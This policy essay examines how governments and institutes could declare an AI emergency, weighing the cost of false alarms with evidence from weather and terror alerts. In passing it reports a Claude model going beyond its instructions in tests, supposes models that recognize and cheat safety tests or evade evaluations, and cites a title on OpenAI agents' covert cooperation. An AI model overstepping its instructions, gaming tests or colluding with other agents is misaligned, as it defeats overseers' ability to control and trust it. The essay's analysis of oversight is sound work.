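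Britain's AI Security Institute is a useful source of evidence because it can publish what it finds, as it did when a Claude model went beyond its instructions in the institute's own tests. But it is not a regulator and can't order a company to stop. It could also lose access to unreleased models if developers resented its reports.

The UN's panel has 40 members, and the General Assembly asked it for reports that are relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". It could tell all governments at once that the danger has become urgent, but it couldn't tell them what to do without exceeding its instructions.

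### A task force without a statute

The Super Intelligence Force sounds the most like an emergency body. Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, an undersecretary of defense and the head of the federal personnel office. But when Trump announced it, he didn't say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). It has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

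Still, the task force's leaders told AI companies in October that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that at its first formal meeting the task force commissioned a study of AI's risks and discussed no new laws or rules. It has 120 days from October 15, or until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Hoefer reports that Emil Michael, one of its leaders, is designing the system companies will use to report incidents. That system could give the task force the data it lacks.

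It also oversees the White House Accord, which Trump and six companies signed in September and which Trump calls "morally binding". On December 3 the task force and the companies set deadlines for the accord's main goals, though it is still nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Standards for controlling models and reviews by company boards have dates in January, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Auditors could eventually supply the evidence for a declaration, but the deadlines don't cover what should happen if an auditor finds something frightening.

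The US president could declare a national emergency alone, under a 1976 law that doesn't define what one is. A declaration makes available more than a hundred powers contained in other laws. Congress wrote none of them to stop a company from training a model, so any attempt to use one that way would probably be challenged in court.

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills proposed by members of Congress, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Department's testing center cap how fast models' capabilities may grow. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt models almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Without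 an established way of deciding when to halt a model, the secretary might be slow to do so.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer encryption methods use different mathematics from the older ones and should withstand quantum computers. The NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some systems now in use, but it did not say what the discoveries were.

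Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, issued a joint statement late that night urging organizations to switch "as soon as possible". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed, that it was a big deal and that he couldn't give all the details yet. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat".

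On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a few more details in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They were keeping their methods secret and moving up their own switch, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

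Banks, hospitals and software firms therefore had to decide whether to hurry on the word of people who wouldn't show them the evidence. It is too early to know how many will. But there were good reasons to believe the warning. Two rival companies had found weaknesses independently, and both were paying to move their own systems early. The British confirmation added some support, although Britain is a close ally that shares intelligence with the United States, so its check was less independent than an outsider's would have been.

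As with incident reports, publishing the details could have helped attackers. Anthropic had taken a different approach in July, when it published two attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One weakened a proposed signature scheme called HAWK, and the other worked only against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

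Mostly, though, the warning was easy to follow because it came with something to do. Suppose a bank expects to replace its encryption by 2030 anyway, and hurrying would cost an extra $1 million but prevent a $50 million breach if the warning is correct. The bank should hurry if it thinks the warning has more than a 2% chance of being correct, so it hardly needs to trust the NSA. Spies may also be storing encrypted messages now to read later, which was already a reason to switch early. And the bank gets much of the benefit even if its competitors do nothing, whereas an AI company that pauses does not.

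The NSA's instructions were specific, too. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, lists some of them, such as making an inventory of existing algorithms and moving to a particular version of the protocol that secures web traffic. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1. A joint warning from intelligence agencies in June had been much vaguer. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes its advice that company leaders "must be confident" their controls would work in a real incident. Executives who already felt confident could follow that advice without doing anything.

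Withholding the details caused confusion. Earlier that week, Anthropic had published research that slightly weakened the mathematical case for two of the new standards, and Otto's article linked the NSA's warning to that research. A reader could easily have concluded that the government was telling everyone to quickly adopt the same standards that the research had cast doubt on. The two companies said publicly three days later that the warning and the research were unrelated.

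The NSA's record gives cryptographers reasons both to trust it and to doubt it, so they can't treat its word as proof. In the 1970s it advised IBM on a cipher called DES, and nobody would explain how the designers had chosen some of the cipher's tables. Critics suspected a back door. Around 1990, outside researchers worked out a powerful new attack and found that the tables resisted it surprisingly well, because the designers had already known about it. But in 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in another standard, and the government withdrew its recommendation of that standard the following year.

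### When there is nothing to upgrade to

In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, since the world was already moving to new ones. Green said this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard mathematical problems that encryption depends on. In that case an agency could still announce an emergency, but it would have no safer standard to recommend.

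An alarm about loss of control would probably be of this second kind. American officials might announce that secret tests had shown the next generation of models to be uncontrollable, and that they couldn't publish the tests without teaching other models to evade them. The obvious response would be to stop training. If a pause would cost a company $10 billion and the disaster would cost it $20 billion, the company would need to be at least 50% sure that pausing would prevent the disaster, compared with the bank's 2%. It would also have to consider what its rivals were doing, and both its lawyers and a judge would ask to see the evidence.

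In February 2020, governments could see what was happening in Wuhan, but most held off because they had no vaccine and the available measures were expensive. This is a discouraging precedent for an AI emergency, because people are unlikely to respond better when the evidence is classified.

Sometimes a company can prove a claim without revealing the secret behind it. If it can fully break a cipher, for example, an outsider could create a new key and challenge the company to recover the hidden half. But many results only make an attack somewhat faster, and Green's post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that these are much harder to check. A computer can verify a proof of the result, but a human expert may still have to judge whether the proof establishes what the company says it does.

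Proving in this way that a model is uncontrollable is likely to be even harder. It would be better to show the evidence to more people in private. If experts chosen by several governments, including China's, watched the tests and said publicly that they agreed, a company could believe the declaration without learning how the tests worked. Governments could also prepare a remedy in advance, for instance by agreeing with developers on how to suspend a training run and who would check that it had stopped.

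### Captured, secretive or afraid to speak

The bodies closest to AI companies have the best information and the most reasons to be lenient with them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes September's accord as a continuation of self-regulation. An auditor who wants a company's business again next year may hesitate to recommend a shutdown. The Super Intelligence Force was also set up to help the United States lead in AI. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

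Japan once had this arrangement in nuclear power, where the safety agency belonged to the same ministry that promoted the industry. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, a parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, and Japan set up a separate regulator in 2012. An AI agency could be made independent of the officials responsible for winning the AI race, but it would then need a legal right to the data that those officials now get as a favor.

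Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials are ignoring an alarm. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced AI but chose not to publish it, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. It may be reasonable to keep test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train models to pass. But that doesn't justify hiding the threshold or the fact that a model has crossed it, because voters need to know about an alarm to ask why nobody acted on it.

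Rivalry between states limits the effect one country's declaration can have abroad. A Chinese developer told by an American agency to stop would reasonably wonder whether the Americans had stopped too. The UN panel was meant to be more neutral, but the United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026. Clayton has argued that "the risk of not being first is high". Even with good evidence of an emergency, an official who believes this will worry that declaring one might slow down his own side.

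Officials have often been reluctant to declare emergencies even without competitive pressure. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an international emergency until August. In internal emails obtained by the Associated Press, WHO officials had worried months earlier that a declaration could anger the affected countries and damage their economies.

The worst case may be the 1985 eruption of Nevado del Ruiz, a volcano in Colombia. That October, scientists presented a map showing the town of Armero in the path of possible mudflows. The volcano erupted on the evening of November 13, and the mud took more than two hours to reach the town. Nobody had ordered a full evacuation, and about 23,000 people died in the disaster. The volcanologist Barry Voight later concluded that the authorities had been unwilling to bear the cost of evacuating early or of a false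 alarm.

An official who declares an emergency too soon is personally blamed, while blame for waiting too long is usually shared by many people. An AI agency could reverse this by making the declaration automatic. When a model crossed a published threshold, the emergency would begin unless a named official canceled it within a day or two and published the reasons. Canceling the emergency would then put that official's career at more risk than letting it proceed.

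## How many false alarms can a warning system afford?

An official who fears a false alarm is weighing the cost of a precaution that may prove needless against the loss it might prevent. Suppose the precaution costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, and would prevent a loss of *L* if it is. If the danger is real with probability *p*, the average loss without the precaution is *pL*. The official should therefore sound the alarm and take the precaution when *pL* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

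For the bank deciding whether to hurry its new encryption, *C* was $1 million and *L* was $50 million, so the threshold was 2%. If the bank acts on 50 such warnings and one is real, it spends $50 million and saves $50 million. It can therefore afford 49 false alarms for every real one. In general, the limit is *L*/*C* − 1 false alarms for every real one.

When the possible loss is very large, acting on an alarm can be worthwhile even if the probability of catastrophe is extremely low. If delaying an AI model for a month costs $1 billion and would prevent a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the delay is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 10,000. Of the alarms raised at that probability, 9,999 in every 10,000 would be false on average. Some alarms would indicate a higher probability, but unless these were common, most alarms would still be false.

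The rule is hard to apply. If the delay has only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the catastrophe, the threshold rises tenfold, to 0.1%. No one can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe that precisely, since people's estimates of extinction risk have differed almost a millionfold depending on how researchers asked the question.

An accurate warning can still look like a false alarm afterwards. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a post on the EA Forum, villagers run out, find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist. If he is right about the 5%, the chance that no wolf appears after any of 20 such warnings is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. That chance rises to 82% if the true risk is only 1% each time. So after 20 trips without finding a wolf, the villagers still can't tell whether he has been exaggerating the risk fivefold.

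### Right about 15% of the time

A good detector can produce mostly false alarms when dangerous models are rare. Suppose a testing institute examines 10,000 AI models, of which 1% are dangerous. Its test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It therefore raises 90 correct alarms about the 100 dangerous models and 495 false ones about the 9,900 safe models, so only about 15% of the 585 alarms are correct.

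An alarm that is right 15% of the time is still worth acting on if the precaution causes less than 15% of the loss it would prevent when the alarm is right. If the test finds nothing, the chance that a model is dangerous falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

Catching more of the dangerous models would hardly make the alarms more reliable. If the test caught 99% of them, its alarms would be right 17% of the time. If it still caught 90% but its error rate on safe models fell from 5% to 1%, its alarms would be right 48% of the time. The institute could also give every flagged model a second test of the same quality. If the two tests' errors were unrelated, an alarm from both would be right about 77% of the time, but the pair would miss 19 of the 100 dangerous models instead of 10. The second test would add little if a model could recognize and cheat both tests in the same way.

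### Do people stop listening?

The cost-loss rule assumes that people obey every alarm. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) adapts the rule to a public that complies less as false alarms become more common.

Suppose that in one year there are ten situations with a 50% chance of danger and a hundred with a 5% chance. A precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50, so it is worth taking whenever the chance of danger is above 2%, as it is in all 110 situations. If everyone complies, warning every time prevents ten losses on average and is worth 500 − 110 = 390, compared with 250 − 10 = 240 for warning only in the ten riskiest situations. But if so many false alarms cut compliance to 40%, warning every time is worth only 156. If the rarer warnings keep compliance at 90%, they are worth 216, so the higher threshold is better.

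*Socio-meteorology* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2021) also found, in a simulation of floods, that forecasters did better to hold back some warnings even when precautions cost nothing, because each false alarm reduced the trust they would need later. Trust mattered more where floods were rare and forecasters had few chances to win it back. This is discouraging for AI, since an institute that warns of a catastrophe may never have the chance to be proved right. However, the simulation assumes that false alarms reduce trust, and researchers disagree about by how much they do.

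Much of the evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Simmons and Sutter controlled for other differences between tornadoes but had no record of who had taken shelter.

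In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning about how they had responded. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves, yet they didn't seem to know that their counties had more false alarms. Nearly 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas over half the warnings were false. People may lose the habit of sheltering without keeping count of false alarms, or these counties may differ in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

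In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's true share of false alarms and whether people said they had taken action. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take more care. After a false alarm, people mostly felt relieved and grateful. Relief rose by 1.63 on a five-point scale and embarrassment by only 0.12, which is reassuring for those who worry that fear of looking foolish will undermine the next alarm.

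By contrast, *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a study of 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan, found that people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. The effect was weaker among those who felt positive about false alarms.

Laboratory experiments give clearer answers, but the stakes are lower. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights. People made worse decisions when the advice produced very many false alarms or very few, but slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. LeClerc and Joslyn reported a significant cry-wolf effect of moderate size, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, although Lim and colleagues and Sawada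 and colleagues both cite the experiment as evidence against such an effect. The literature is therefore a little less divided than it looks.

For *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2018), Bolton and Katok paid students to play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. The loss came up half the time on average, so without further information it was better to take the risk. Students followed advice to pay 62% of the time when it came without a probability. When they saw only the probability, they paid in 88% of the rounds in which paying was the right choice. False alarms made them less willing to pay, especially if they had only the advice, but no less willing to follow advice to take the risk, which most would have done anyway. For an AI company, carrying on is the default and pausing costs money, so a loss of trust would mainly affect warnings to pause.

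### What may reconcile the findings

Part of the disagreement probably comes from where researchers looked. In Lim and colleagues' sample, the average county's warnings were false 87% of the time, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggest that only large differences in reliability matter. If so, the effect of false alarms would be hard to detect in a region where nearly all warnings are false.

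The reason for a false alarm also matters. Some of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed described a false alarm as a reasonable warning about a storm that then changed course, while 35% described it as a warning that should not have been issued. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing from University College London's Warning Research Centre, concludes that people usually respond just as well to the next alarm if they understand why the last one was false. Residents of Carnation, Washington, had no such reassurance when a faulty system repeatedly told them that the dam upstream was failing. One resident said of the siren, "I just don't trust it anymore." Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time it sounded and eventually found that nobody else was coming.

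People can also tire of alarms they still believe. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from 17 million devices to track how people moved after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. At first people moved quickly to safety, but they responded much less as the war went on. Neither false alarms nor more underground sheltering explained the change. The response was weakest where people had recently spent a long time under alert. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that 8% to 15% of civilian casualties in the later months could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first.

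*Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (2025) found a similar decline within a single emergency, using phone data from Chile's 2024 wildfires. The first alerts prompted people to leave immediately and later ones had less effect, though by then many of those willing to leave had presumably gone.

People's tolerance for false alarms probably also depends on how much they lose by responding. Sheltering from a tornado means a few minutes in a bathroom or basement, so a false alarm is easy to forgive. A company that has lost billions of dollars to a needless pause will remember it, and so will its investors. The reassuring tornado surveys are therefore a better guide to AI warnings that cause little disruption than to those that cause large losses.

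### Two alarms that hardly ever went down

In March 2002 the United States introduced a terrorism alert system with five color-coded levels, from green to red. It never used the two lowest. The national level moved between yellow and orange, and the level for air travel stayed at orange or above from August 2006 until the government retired the system in 2011. Officials mostly asked the public to be vigilant, so people had little to do differently when the level rose to orange.

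The replacement was meant to issue alerts, each with an expiry date, only for specific, credible threats. Its threshold was so high that by December 2015 it had not issued a single alert, despite several deadly attacks, and the government added a milder kind of notice. The first system's threshold had been so low that people stopped paying attention to its warnings.

The Doomsday Clock has stayed at a high level of alarm for longer. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, moved it closer to midnight than ever before, citing nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI. After the Cold War it stood at 17 minutes to midnight, and the Bulletin has since switched from counting minutes to counting seconds, as the Associated Press (2026) notes in *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight*. In the statement published with the new time, the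 Bulletin asks governments for specific actions, such as American and Russian talks on limiting nuclear arsenals. But no government has agreed to do anything at 85 seconds that it would not do at 89, the previous year's setting. The time also doesn't show which danger has grown.

The Doomsday Clock is mainly meant to get newspapers to write about global risks every January, and it does that well. But it would be a bad model for an AI alarm, because nobody could ever show that a given setting was wrong.

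### Harm beyond lost trust

People who raise an alarm can start the race they fear. The letter Einstein signed in 1939 warned Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and it helped launch the American project. By 1942 Germany had given up on a full-scale effort, but the United States carried on. A government that hears that a rival's AI has become dangerously powerful may likewise decide that it needs one. A warning that the system could harm its owner too gives rivals less reason to race, but a government may still believe that it could control what its rivals could not. Offering a joint, verified pause along with the alarm would at least give rivals an alternative to racing.

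Politics could also divide the response, as it did with COVID-19. If a president declares an AI emergency, many of the other party's voters may decide it is fake. Liberals and conservatives were already drifting apart on AI without any official alarm, so staying quiet does not keep the subject neutral. Legislators from both parties could agree on a threshold before anyone knows who will be in office when a model crosses it, which would make the alarm harder to dismiss as a partisan trick.

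People who want power can exploit emergencies. Tom Ridge, the first US secretary of homeland security, later wrote that colleagues had pressed to raise the terrorism alert just before the 2004 election, and that he had wondered whether their motive was political. The alert level did not change. Emergency powers can also be hard to end. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors have renewed it every year for more than four decades. But without a prepared law, a government facing a frightening AI incident would probably stretch its existing powers. It seems safer to write a narrow law beforehand, in calm conditions, allowing officials to halt a training run but not to censor the people discussing it.

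People can use an alarm as an excuse to wait until it sounds. Anyone who heard that the July hack fell below California's reporting threshold could easily have concluded that it was not serious. But refusing to build an alarm would not stop people from waiting, since Yudkowsky's original complaint was that they were waiting for one that did not exist. If a threshold is published, others can at least ask those who wait what they are doing to prepare for it. The threshold works better still if levels below it also carry duties.

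### Cheap steps first, and a way back down

The cost-loss rule suggests how to set those levels. The table uses invented costs and a possible loss of $1 trillion. For simplicity, it assumes that each step alone would prevent the loss.

| Step | Cost | Worth taking when the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| Watch everything the model does | $10 million | 0.001% |
| Delay its release | $2 billion | 0.2% |
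| Stop training more capable models | $10 billion | 1% |

Cheap steps are usually less effective. If close monitoring would prevent the disaster only one time in ten, its threshold rises to 0.01%, still far below the other thresholds. An agency can therefore ask for monitoring early and often, and save its credibility for the rare occasions when it wants training to stop. The Ukrainian experience is a reason to keep top-level alerts short as well as rare.

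Testing is a particularly good early step because it can move a model up or down the ladder. A model with a 1% chance of being dangerous is borderline for a halt. After the institute's test, the chance is either about 15%, which clearly justifies a halt, or about 0.1%, which justifies only monitoring. The test may cost very little compared with halting every borderline model.

Each alarm should come with reasons and a probability. Bolton and Katok found that explaining how advice was derived was little substitute for giving the odds. If an institute says there is a 15% chance that a model is dangerous and the model turns out to be safe, people have less cause to feel deceived than if it had called the model dangerous. After a false alarm, the institute should also publish why it was false. Trainor and colleagues note that American forecasters have no mechanism for telling the public that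 a tornado warning was a false alarm, or why. An AI institute would have to keep some information secret, but it could usually say whether a test had been faulty, the model had been safe or a precaution had worked. Reporting that a precaution worked matters most, because a disaster that people prevent looks just like a false alarm.

Finally, someone has to be able to call the alarm off. In January 2020 the government of Ontario mistakenly alerted millions of people to an incident at a nuclear power station. Rozdilsky and Baldasaro report that it took 108 minutes to send a correction. An AI alarm would need a quick way to cancel a mistake. Lifting a pause that was called for good reason would need to be slower, because the companies losing money would press to end it early. The agency could publish in advance what evidence would end the pause, and set a date by which it must either lift the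 pause or give new reasons for keeping it. Companies are more likely to stop work for an alarm if they know what would allow them to resume.
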